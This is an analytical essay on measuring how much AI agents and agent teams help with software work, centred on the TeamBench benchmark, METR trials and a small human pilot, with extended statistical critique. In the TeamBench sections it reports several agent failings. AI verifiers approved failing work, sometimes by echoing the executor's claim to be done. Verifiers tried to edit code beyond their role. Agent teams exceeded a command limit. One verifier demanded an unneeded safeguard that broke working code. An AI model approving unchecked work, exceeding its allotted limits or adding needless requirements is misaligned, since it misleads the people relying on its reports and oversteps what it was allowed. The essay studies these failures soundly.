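An older approach is to give every developer the same task. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers one complex programming task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Engineers with AI features finished it about 21% faster than those without, although the confidence interval was wide.

METR used this design again in November 2026 for the pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

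Participants in the pilot could not withhold difficult tasks, none had to work without AI, and the pilot counted only the time people spent working themselves. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it does not show how much either adds to a person working alone. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, and Fable 5's advantage might be smaller on work where quality is a matter of judgement.

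Leaving out the no-AI condition also avoids a problem that would remain even if everyone took part and finished every task. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20 hours without AI and 4 with it. A trial today would find a saving of 80%, but the saving compared with 2024 would be 50%. The 80% figure is right for a company that wants to know what would happen if its AI tools stopped working, but it overstates how much AI has improved on the way people used to work.

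### What the model could do alone

Neither of METR's two trials tested a model working alone, so they can measure augmentation but not synergy. Strictly speaking, they measure the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the first trial's labelled recordings, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

METR (2025) provides some evidence of what agents could do alone at the time. Researchers reviewed 15 code changes that agents had written without help, for tasks that had taken the original human developers an average of 1.3 hours. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each change usable. Even the changes that passed all the human-written tests needed at least 15 minutes more work.

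The researchers estimated that repairing an agent's attempt would take 42 minutes, 46% less time than writing the code by hand, but nobody timed the repairs. The estimate seems to conflict with the slowdown in the first trial, but developers in that trial also spent time writing prompts and trying out suggestions that they then threw away.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, but passing the tests still does not guarantee usable code. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, includes a March 2026 study of how recent agents performed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. A trial that counted every passing solution as finished work would therefore overstate what the model can do alone, and could miss synergy that developers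 create by correcting its code.

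## TeamBench: one person, a person with two agents, or three people

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests models working without people, unlike METR's two trials. It compares one AI agent with a team of three on fixed tasks marked by a program. A small pilot study put people in the same roles. *TeamBench* found that a team of agents did about as well on average as a single agent, and that the agents checking the work approved about half of the submissions that failed. It also concluded that teams help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones, but its way of sorting the tasks could produce much of that pattern by chance.

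### Three roles with separate permissions

In most tests of agent teams, only the instructions separate the roles. One copy of a model has instructions to plan and another to check, but nothing stops the checker from rewriting the code itself. TeamBench runs each role in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files the role may use:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
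| Full requirements | Reads | No access | Reads |
| Project files | No access | Reads and edits | Reads only |
| Running commands | No | Yes | No |
| Final verdict | No | No | Writes |

The executor gets a short brief instead of the full requirements, so it depends on the planner's messages for the details. The verifier can read the executor's test logs but cannot run tests.

Of the benchmark's 851 task templates, 650 come from bug reports for open-source software. The researchers wrote another 161 so that essential constraints appear only in the full requirements. A grading program runs checks on the finished files. A run passes only if it meets every check, and its partial score is the share of checks it meets, so work that meets nine out of ten fails with a partial score of 0.9.

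Kim and colleagues tested whether the access limits matter by running teams of agents with and without them on 25 tasks. The pass rates were almost the same, at 40.5% with the limits and 42.7% without. But the teams worked quite differently. Verifiers tried to edit the code 72 times with the limits and 256 times without them.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026), a newer benchmark, divides the work further by giving four or five agents different private files and approval powers, as in a company where several people must agree before a change ships.

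### One task, start to finish

One TeamBench task is a software project in three programming languages that no longer builds, because each language's tools look for the files in a different place. The project contains three plausible file layouts, and the correct one is identified only in the full requirements.

The planner reads the requirements, finds the correct layout and sends it to the executor, which rearranges the files to match. The verifier compares the result with the requirements and rejects two attempts that break the build, and the executor tries again. The final version passes every check and scores 1.00.

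A single agent with full access scored 0.45 on this task because it spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build. A single agent with only the brief chose the wrong layout and scored 0.10.

Kim and colleagues pair this with a task on which the team did harm. The task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. A single agent scored 0.25, and a planner and executor without a verifier scored 0.33. Adding a verifier brought the score back down to 0.25, because the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard and the executor broke something that had worked when adding it.

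Information also gets lost between the roles. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained on average 79% of the essential terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The executor may have acted on some requirements without repeating the terms, so the true loss is probably smaller.

### Single agents and teams of agents

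The main comparison covers 13 models on 90 tasks, with the same model in all three roles. The table shows the pass rates of the eight that did best:

| Model | One agent | One agent with only the brief | Team of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
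| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8% | 25.6% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% |

Newer generations, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, have since superseded the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the table. All the results on TeamBench's website date from 6 May 2026.

Across these eight models, teams passed about 7 percentage points more tasks than single agents with full access. Most of this gain comes from four models whose single-agent scores look suspiciously low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the tasks when it could read the full requirements and 27.8% when it could not. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also did worse with the full requirements. Extra information should not make an agent so much worse, so something other than ability probably lowered these scores.

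If we compare each team with the better of the two single agents, the teams go from leading by 7 points on average to trailing by about 1. But choosing the higher of two noisy scores inflates the single-agent score, perhaps by 2 or 3 points here, so the teams and the single agents performed about equally well.

Missing certificates account for most of a similar gap in an earlier set of runs. At the end of each task, an agent must write a short file certifying the result, and single agents often omit it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reanalysed runs of six models on 28 TeamBench tasks. Under the default marking, teams passed 35.4% and single agents 15.9%. When Heng also passed runs whose only fault was the missing certificate, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.18). The table above already counts such runs as passes, so missing certificates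 cannot explain the odd scores there.

Kim and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash on a larger set of 155 tasks. The team's average partial score was 0.5 points higher than the single agent's on a 100-point scale (p = 0.20), and it did better on 68 of the tasks. The team makes two to three times as many calls to the model, so it had more computing to work with. According to TeamBench's website, a comparison with equal numbers of calls is still in progress. On a subset of 28 tasks, the researchers told the single agent to plan first or to work in two phases. Neither instruction raised its score, and the team stayed about 5 points ahead.

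Heng ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on three hard TeamBench tasks, five times each. The teams' average partial score was 0.820, and a single agent with a matched budget scored 0.873. Neither fully passed any run. One task allowed 20 commands in total. Every team issued between 57 and 72, while the single agent always stayed within the limit. Showing the team a running count helped only slightly, and four of five teams still exceeded the limit. A program that blocked the 21st command kept them within it. Three tasks are too few to show that single GPT-6 agents generally do better, but they illustrate a problem that only teams have. Each agent had a good reason for its own commands, and none was responsible for the total.

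### How often verifiers approved failing work

To study the verifiers, Kim and colleagues used three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) in every possible combination of roles. Of 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict:

| | Verifier approved | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Work that passed the grader | 285 | 20 |
| Work that failed the grader | 384 | 394 |

The false acceptance rate was therefore 49.4% (384 of 778). It ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim to have finished.

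Reading the table by column is more helpful for someone deciding whether to use the work. Only 43% of approved submissions were correct, compared with 28% of all submissions, so an approval was weak evidence that the work was correct. A rejection was much more informative, since 95% of rejected submissions had failed.

The 49.4% false acceptance rate leaves out the 942 runs without a verdict, which had errors, ran out of time or never reached the verifier. If each of them counts as a failing submission that the verifier rejected, the rate falls to 22.3%. On the tasks whose grading the researchers had audited, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%. All three rates are high for a final check, but the verifiers had to judge the code without running it.

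It is less clear whether the verifier made the work worse. With Gemini 3 Flash on the 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. In the runs Heng reanalysed, removing it lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. Both results could be right, because a verifier that sometimes gets the last error fixed and sometimes causes damage can raise the pass rate while lowering the average partial score. Some of the drop in Heng's pass rate may also come from missing certificates, since nobody in the smaller team has the job of writing one.

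Newer AI reviewers may err in the other direction, by rejecting correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), six AI reviewers, including GPT-6 Luna, accepted only about 1% of faulty programs but rejected 11% to 16% of correct ones, depending on the prompt. Their task differed from that of TeamBench's verifiers, so we cannot credit the whole improvement to better models.

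### Do teams help most on hard tasks?

Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks by the single agent's score and divided them into fifths. In the lowest fifth, where the single agent scored between 0 and 0.22, the team outscored it by 15.7 points (95% interval 5.8 to 25.7). In the next fifth, the team scored 8.8 points higher. In the other three, it scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower. They concluded that a team gives useful structure to an agent that is making little progress but interferes with one that would have succeeded anyway.

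The trouble is that the same score both sorts the tasks and serves as the baseline. Suppose teams and single agents have a true average of 0.5 on every task, but luck gives the single agent 0.3 on half of them and 0.7 on the rest. The team's luck is unrelated, so its scores average 0.5 in both halves:

| | Single agent | Team | Apparent gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with low single-agent scores | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
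| Tasks with high single-agent scores | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The team seems to help on "hard" tasks and hurt on "easy" ones, although all the tasks are equally hard and the team makes no difference to any of them. Running the single agent twice, sorting the tasks by the first run and comparing the team with the second run would remove these apparent effects, because the second run would average 0.5 in both halves.

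Kim and colleagues do not mention separate runs for sorting. They report 1,165 runs for 155 tasks under five conditions, or about 1.5 runs per task in each condition, which is too few to average out much of the random variation between runs.

Luck can matter a lot on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times in the same configuration, and the outcome varied on 16 of 32 test points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one agent would solve about 53% of 500 programming tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time. TeamBench used a temperature of zero, which should make a model's output least random, but they found no less variation between runs at that setting.

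We can estimate roughly how much luck it would take to produce the whole pattern. If the team truly makes no difference, then:

Apparent gain = share of the variation due to luck × (average score − group's score)

The average score on these tasks was about 0.59. The lowest fifth scored perhaps 0.11 and the highest perhaps 0.95. If a third of the variation in single-agent scores came from luck, the apparent effects would be:

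Lowest fifth: ⅓ × (0.59 − 0.11) = +0.16

Highest fifth: ⅓ × (0.59 − 0.95) = −0.12

The reported effects were +0.157 and about −0.10. The formula fits the middle fifth less well. Scores there were probably close to the average, so luck should have produced almost no change, but the team still lost at least 6.8 points. With only 31 tasks in each fifth, that loss could be due to chance.

Luck could plausibly account for a third of the variation in TeamBench scores, but nobody has measured its share. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores, and luck accounted for more than half. Luck's share is probably smaller in TeamBench because its tasks differ so much in difficulty.

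Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial readings, a pattern that disappeared under a better analysis. But such patterns can also be real. In *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale*, people whose breathing suffered most after exercise gained most from an asthma drug. To estimate how much of this was noise, the researchers compared the results of 45 people who had taken the placebo test twice. Between the two placebo tests, the pattern was less than a quarter as strong as it was with the drug. A second set of single-agent runs would similarly show how much of the pattern in TeamBench is noise.

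### What the other checks settle

Kim and colleagues tested several explanations for the difficulty pattern, but none of their tests rules out luck. One asked whether teams help because the planner passes on the requirements. If so, they reasoned, teams should gain most on tasks where a single agent does much better with the full requirements than without them. They found the opposite, a correlation of −0.45 between these two quantities:

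Value of the requirements = single agent's score − score with only the brief

Gain from the team = team's score − single agent's score

The single agent's score is added in one measure and subtracted in the other, so a lucky run by the single agent makes the requirements look more valuable and the team less valuable. If the three scores differed only by independent random variation of the same size, the correlation would be −0.5. The reported −0.45 is so close to this that it gives almost no evidence about how teams work.

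Another check found no relationship between single agents' running times and their scores. This counts against the idea that they failed because they ran out of time, but it doesn't show whether their low scores would recur. A third check compared an executor alone with an executor and a verifier on hard tasks and found no difference. Neither arrangement includes a planner, so the result is better evidence about verifiers than about planning.

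The researchers also fitted a curve to results from several models. On that curve, the team's gain over a single agent was largest, at about 8 points, where the single agent scored 0.54. On the 155 tasks, the gain was largest where the single agent scored lowest. The researchers explain that the two analyses used different sets of tasks and address different questions. However, both relate the team's gain to the single-agent score, which is also used to calculate that gain.

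Grouping tasks by something other than score gives better evidence. By subject, teams gained most on testing, specifications and company policies, and lost most on data pipelines, incident response and projects in several languages. Many of these groups are small, so their order is uncertain. On five tasks that gave the planner a specialist tool, such as a security scanner, teams of Gemini models averaged 61%, compared with 37% for single agents. Teams can probably help when the work is suited to being divided, but we can't tell from the sorted scores how often that happens.

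### People in the same roles

The human pilot used an online version of TeamBench with the same file restrictions. Eighteen people completed 40 sessions on 21 tasks. In solo mode, one person had full access. In hybrid mode, one person acted as the verifier while AI agents planned and edited. In team mode, three people each took one role. Some people took part in more than one mode.

Participants in the hybrid and team modes gave their own verdict on the finished work. Kim and colleagues later ran the final files from every session through the grading program:

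| | One person | Person with two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Participants reported a pass | Not recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Grader confirmed a pass | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Median partial score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

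The confirmed passes are minimum figures because the researchers could not fully recreate one of the tests when they regraded the files. They consider the partial scores more reliable.

The leading mode varied by measure. The hybrids were fastest and had the most confirmed passes, at 24% compared with 8% for people alone. People alone were level with the hybrids on mean partial score and slightly ahead on the median. The teams of three came last on all of these measures, although every team reported success. Because the modes mostly worked on different tasks, these results describe the sessions and do not rank the modes.

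The human teams' mean score is far below their median because a few teams scored very low. At least six of the 11 sessions scored 0.83 or more, so the other five averaged about a third at most.

The times also understate the labor a team uses. Three people working for 26 minutes use 78 person-minutes, about seven times the median of 11 for one person working alone, while a person with two agents uses 3. An employer would need a large improvement in quality to justify the extra labor, and the pilot found no such improvement.

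In the hybrids, the agents had already planned and carried out the work and the person only had to review it, so the 3 minutes measure how long people were willing to spend checking. Nine of the 17 sessions lasted under 3 minutes. A hybrid in which the person planned the work or wrote part of the code might have given quite different results. The pilot also has no matching scores for agents working alone, so it cannot test for synergy.

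People approved almost everything they reviewed and were no stricter than the AI verifiers. They approved at least 12 of the 13 hybrid submissions that failed regrading and all 11 of the human teams' submissions. The problem with the regrading makes their reviewing look worse than it was, and many of the rejected submissions were nearly complete.

### What participants thought

In the surveys, members of human teams rated the verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5, about the same as the executor's efficiency (3.72) and early planning (3.69). Hybrid participants rated the AI planner's usefulness at 3.76 and the AI executor's quality at 3.59. People who had worked alone thought a teammate would have helped more (3.00 to 3.17, depending on the role) than extra time (2.17).

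The team members returned 32 surveys, in which they could choose up to three reasons for their difficulties. They chose time pressure 17 times and information missing between roles 14 times. We would expect missing information when one person has the requirements and another has the files.

Only four chose missed verification. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the AI verifiers' 49% false acceptance rate and suggest that checking is valuable and that current models do it badly. The regraded results suggest a simpler explanation. The human verifiers had approved every submission, including the poor ones, and participants who believed they had passed had little reason to blame the checking.

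## How uneven tasks, excluded sessions and pairing change the result

In the TeamBench pilot, people working with two AI agents passed the most tasks and teams of three people passed none, but the three modes were mostly tested on different tasks. Kim and colleagues published their session counts and analysis rules in an appendix, so readers can check how much these details could change the results. The pilot has too few sessions to show every effect, so several examples below use invented numbers.

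### Which mode did which tasks

Participants chose a task on the pilot's website, then a mode and a role. Because nobody assigned these at random, a difference between the modes may come from who chose each mode or which tasks they chose. For example, someone with a hard task may be more likely to look for teammates.

Kim and colleagues selected 20 target tasks to represent the benchmark, and participants worked on 13 of them. People working alone did five tasks and teams of three did five; the two groups shared two tasks, one on code review and one on testing. People working with agents did five tasks that nobody attempted in the other modes.

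The modes overlapped more outside the target set, where participants did another eight tasks. Solo sessions covered five of these, hybrid sessions six and team sessions three, so at least three of the tasks with hybrid sessions must also have had solo or team sessions. But the pilot's 40 sessions cover 29 combinations of task and mode, an average of 1.4 sessions each, far too few to compare the modes on any one task.

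Kim and colleagues warn that the teams' tasks were mostly difficult, with 5 of 7 classed as hard or expert. But their table of sessions lists 8 team tasks. They count 10 team sessions in some places and 11 in others, so the figure of 7 tasks may date from before the last session.

Neither total shows that the teams had harder tasks than the other participants. Of 153 tasks the researchers wrote themselves, 120 (78%) are hard or expert, so 5 of 7 (71%) is close to what a random choice would give. At least three of the hybrids' five target tasks were also hard or expert. The warning may still be right, because tasks with the same label can differ a lot in difficulty, but supporting it would require the same count for all three modes.

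### Reweighting by difficulty

An uneven mix of tasks can reverse a result. In this invented example, the team is better at both easy and hard tasks:

| | Pass rate on easy tasks | Pass rate on hard tasks | Share of easy tasks | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 30% | 75% | 68% |
| Team | 85% | 40% | 25% | 51% |

The team trails by 16 points overall only because three-quarters of its tasks were hard. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to apply the same mix of tasks to both modes:

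Adjusted pass rate = (share of easy tasks × pass rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × pass rate on hard tasks)

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the person would pass 55% and the team 62.5%, so the team leads by 7.5 points.

In this example, the team leads with any mix of easy and hard tasks. If it passed only 75% of the easy tasks, it would be 5 points behind on those and 10 points ahead on the hard ones. It would then lead overall only if more than a third of the tasks were hard. Analysts should choose the mix before they see the results, or report easy and hard tasks separately. The difficulty ratings also have to come from something other than the scores being compared. Otherwise luck can produce a pattern, as it may have when Kim and colleagues sorted tasks by the single agent's score.

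Reweighting can't make up for missing data. Suppose 2 of the pilot's 11 team sessions were on easy tasks and 9 on hard ones. If easy and hard tasks count equally, the two easy sessions carry half the weight, so changing the result of one moves the adjusted rate by 25 points. Item response models, like the one for ChatBench, estimate a separate difficulty for each task, but they too need some people or tasks to appear in more than one mode. Within the pilot's target set, the hybrids share no tasks with anyone else, so any adjustment has to assume that different tasks with the same label are equally hard.

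### A filter for hybrid sessions only

Under Kim and colleagues' analysis rules, a hybrid session counts in comparisons of results only if it lasted at least five minutes and the participant reported little overriding of the grader (1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 5). Solo and team sessions only have to pass an attention check.

The published counts imply that between zero and eight of the 17 hybrid sessions qualify. Nine sessions lasted under 3 minutes, five lasted between 3 and 10 minutes, and three lasted more than 10 minutes, so between three and eight lasted at least five minutes. Eight participants reported little overriding, but their sessions could include all of those that lasted at least five minutes or none of them.

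The appendix says the reported averages use the filter, but the results table includes all 17 hybrid sessions. Including them all was the better choice, because the filter removes much of the behaviour the experiment was meant to study. We would expect false acceptance most in very short sessions, and someone who often overrides the grader may be approving work that it rejected.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

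| Sessions counted | Hybrid passes | Solo passes | Hybrid's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | −5 points |
| Only hybrid sessions of at least five minutes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | +20 points |

The 80% figure covers only the people who took their time, who may have been more careful or more skilled than the others. A company that gives everyone the same agents will also have employees who approve work after two minutes.

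Applying the five-minute rule to the solo sessions too would not solve the problem. A short hybrid session may mean that the person barely looked at the work, while a short solo session may mean that the task was easy or the person gave up. To find out whether careful review helps, researchers could randomly assign half of the hybrid participants to a version in which the approval button stays locked for five minutes, then compare the two groups without excluding anyone.

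Kim and colleagues fixed their rules before they reopened the data for analysis, which makes it harder to choose a rule for the result it gives. A rule fixed early can still make the comparison unfair if it depends on what participants did in one of the modes. Rules based on information from before the session, such as a programming test that everyone takes, avoid this problem if they are the same for every mode.

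*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields, recommends reporting every exclusion with its reason and giving results with and without exclusions. It also recommends that the main analysis keep participants in their assigned groups, whatever they did afterwards. For a study like the pilot, I would report the result for all sessions first and treat the filtered result as a description of one kind of user.

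### Sessions without a result

The short hybrid sessions have known results, so analysts can include them. Abandoned sessions are harder to handle. The pilot counted only the 40 sessions that participants finished and filled in a survey for, so its scores are too high if people tended to give up on tasks they were failing.

When results are missing, analysts can bound the pass rate by counting every missing session first as a failure and then as a pass. Suppose 20 solo sessions are all completed and 60% pass, while 20 people start a hybrid session, 4 abandon it, and 10 of the other 16 pass. The hybrid pass rate is 62.5% among completed sessions, but it would be 50% if all 4 missing sessions were failures and 70% if they were all passes. Because that range includes the solo rate, the data don't show which mode did better.

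How to count a missing session depends on why it is missing. If someone gives up, the work is not done, so it is usually right to count the session as a failure. That may be wrong if the server crashed, because the person might well have passed.

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment with teams of agents. They compared agents that could see one another's conversation history with agents that had separate histories, and planned 150 runs for each. The last two columns of the table show the bounds:

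| | Runs with a result | Pass rate | If missing runs failed | If missing runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate histories | 148 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| Shared history | 102 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 64.7% |

Sharing the history seems to help by 7.5 points if we ignore the 48 missing runs and to hurt by 7.3 points if we count them as failures. All 48 were from Gemini 3 Flash, which had reached its usage quota. Each of the three models had 50 planned runs, so the 48.0% with the shared history comes almost entirely from the other two models, while the 40.5% without it covers all three. Among the 100 pairs of runs with a result in both conditions, there was no clear difference (p = 0.77). Kim and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, which seems right. The quota was unrelated to task difficulty, so counting the missing runs as failures is probably too pessimistic, but the data still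 show almost nothing about how sharing the history affects Gemini.

### When one member leaves a team

Researchers often drop a whole team if one member leaves. This affects larger teams more, even if individuals are equally likely to leave in every mode:

Share of teams lost = 1 − (1 − individual dropout rate)^(team size)

If 5% of individuals drop out, the study loses 5% of people working alone, 10% of pairs, 14% of teams of three and 26% of teams of six.

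Excluding sessions biases the comparison if people leave when the work is going badly. Suppose 50 of 100 solo participants and 50 of 100 teams of three would pass, and everyone who leaves would have failed. After 5 solo participants and 14 teams are excluded, the solo pass rate is 50 of 95, or 53%, and the team rate is 50 of 86, or 58%. The teams appear about 5 points better, although the two modes are equally good.

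Excluding a whole group when one member fails to finish can turn a small dropout rate into a larger loss of data. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how groups elect a leader, enrolled 824 people and used this rule, which left 748 people in 187 groups of four. This 9% loss could result from only about 2.4% of individuals leaving independently. The rule probably did little harm to the study's main comparison, because all groups had the same size and dropout was similar in both conditions. It would do more harm in a study that compared people working alone with teams, or pairs of people with pairs of one person and an AI agent, because agents do not leave.

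The safest approach is to keep the team in the analysis and score whatever it submits, counting nothing submitted as a failure.

### Comparing results task by task

If a person and a model attempt the same tasks, analysts can avoid difficulty skew by comparing them on each one. Kim and colleagues plan to do this with McNemar's exact test, which suits results that are either a pass or a failure. Here is an invented set of 20 tasks:

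| | Model passed | Model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person passed | 6 | 7 |
| Person failed | 2 | 5 |

The person passed 13 tasks (65%) and the model 8 (40%), a difference of 25 points. The test uses only the nine tasks on which they had different results, because the other 11 don't favour either of them. If neither had a real advantage, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that nine tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 2, in either direction. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences, and 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of them have two heads or fewer:

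p = 2 × 46 ÷ 512 = 0.18

A lead of 25 points could therefore easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −2 to 52 points. This is more informative than the p-value alone, because the same nine disagreements among 200 tasks would still give a p-value of 0.18 but a difference of only 2.5 points.

Very small sets of tasks cannot give a clear result. If five disagreements all favour the person, p is 2 ÷ 2⁵ = 0.063. It takes at least six to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 (2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.031). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would take at least nine disagreements.

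Pairing can also change the conclusion when the scores stay the same. Suppose a person passes 36 of 60 tasks and a model 28. An analyst who ignores which tasks they were gets a p-value of about 0.14. With pairing, the answer depends on where the two differed:

| Tasks only the person passed | Tasks only the model passed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the person passed everything the model passed and eight more tasks, which is fairly strong evidence of an advantage. In the second, each often succeeded where the other failed, so the lead of eight tasks could be luck. The second row might be more interesting to someone building a hybrid because the person, the model or both passed 48 of the 60 tasks, compared with 36 in the first row.

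The exact test is also more cautious than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) examined 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. A test at the 5% level may give a false alarm up to 5% of the time, but the exact test did so only 2% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For the split of 7 to 2, this gives 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11.

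The mid-p version would be a better choice for the TeamBench study too, but it would not make up for a shortage of tasks. Averaged over the settings Fagerland and colleagues tried, an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference required 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p version, but the pilot's target set contains 20 tasks. These averages are only a rough guide because the number of pairs needed depends heavily on how often the person and the model disagree.

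### Repeated people, tasks and model runs

McNemar's test treats each pair as independent evidence. Suppose six people attempt one task and all pass, while a model attempts it once and fails. Pairing each person with that one model run gives six disagreements in the same direction and a p-value of 0.03, but all the evidence against the model comes from a single failure, which might not happen again.

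The model's results vary. Kim and colleagues gave three models different roles in a team and tried each arrangement on three versions of every task. In 28.9% of the combinations of arrangement and task, the team passed some versions and failed others. Each model therefore needs several runs per task. The analyst can then calculate each task's pass rate for the people and for the model, and compare the differences across tasks.

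In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging results from five successive versions of a model increased the ratio of a measured difference to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

Comparisons should also use the same version of each task. A program generates each TeamBench task from a number called a seed, which changes details such as settings, field names and the location of a bug. If a person and a model get different seeds, one may get an easier version. Kim and colleagues' rules therefore pair results by both task and seed. The researchers regraded the human sessions with the expected answers for seed 0, so the model runs in the comparison should also use seed 0.

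The same people also appear repeatedly in the pilot. Six people did the 12 solo sessions, ten did the 17 hybrid sessions, and nine filled the 33 places in the 11 team sessions. If two or three of those nine were unusually good or bad at the work, they could have affected most of the team results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for results related in this way. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers another method, which is to resample whole clusters. For the solo mode, a program would repeatedly draw six people at random, allowing repeats, and include all the sessions of each person it drew. The resulting interval would usually be wider than one that treats the 12 sessions as independent, but six people are too few for it to be reliable. The best remedy is to recruit more people rather than ask the same ones to do more tasks.

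### Correcting for several comparisons

Kim and colleagues plan one comparison each for solo, hybrid and team modes. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The Holm correction reduces this to 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to equal that value.

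Three tests in their study of agent teams with and without enforced roles show the effect:

| Unadjusted p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.038 | 3 | 0.113 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.907 |
| 0.77 | 1 | 0.907 |

The first result would have passed the usual significance threshold on its own, but it does not after the correction. In the human study, no result could be significant unless at least one comparison had seven disagreements in the same direction, since six would give an adjusted p-value of about 0.09.

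The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made. *evalci* therefore applies it to all pairs of models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

Kim and colleagues set rules for comparing solo people with single agents and human teams with teams of agents, but name no counterpart for the hybrids. The obvious counterpart is the same AI planner and executor with an AI verifier. Comparing the two would show what happens when a person replaces the AI verifier, which the pilot's other comparisons cannot show.

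### How many sessions the plan requires

Under the pilot's rules, the researchers may report a pass rate for a task only if it has at least 10 sessions in the relevant mode, and an average for the mode only if at least eight tasks meet that minimum. No task in the pilot can meet it. Even if the sessions were as concentrated as possible, one task could have had at most 3 solo, 7 hybrid or 4 team sessions:

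| Mode | Sessions | Tasks | Most sessions possible on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Person with two agents | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Three people | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The rule refers to "participant-sessions", so each member of a team might count separately. One team task could then reach 12, but the rule for averages would still require seven more tasks to do so. By the researchers' standard, the pilot's average pass rates therefore describe only the sessions that took place.

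In the full study, the researchers aim to run at least 10 sessions in each of the three modes on each of the 20 target tasks, or 600 in total. Because each team session needs three people, participants would have to fill 1,000 places. Only hybrid sessions that pass the filter count toward the target. At most 8 of the pilot's 17 hybrid sessions would have qualified, and at that rate the researchers would need at least 425 to obtain 200 that count, bringing the total to at least 825 sessions. Dropping the filter would save money and make the comparison fairer.

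Even 600 sessions would cover only 20 tasks. That may be enough to compare the modes on those tasks, but it is a small sample for conclusions about software work in general. Spreading the same number of sessions over 60 tasks, with about three per mode on each, would make the results for single tasks less precise, but the average would probably generalize better to other tasks.

### What counts as a human baseline

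Kim and colleagues graded people and models with the same program, which helps, but a human score also depends on the conditions under which people worked, which researchers often don't report. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

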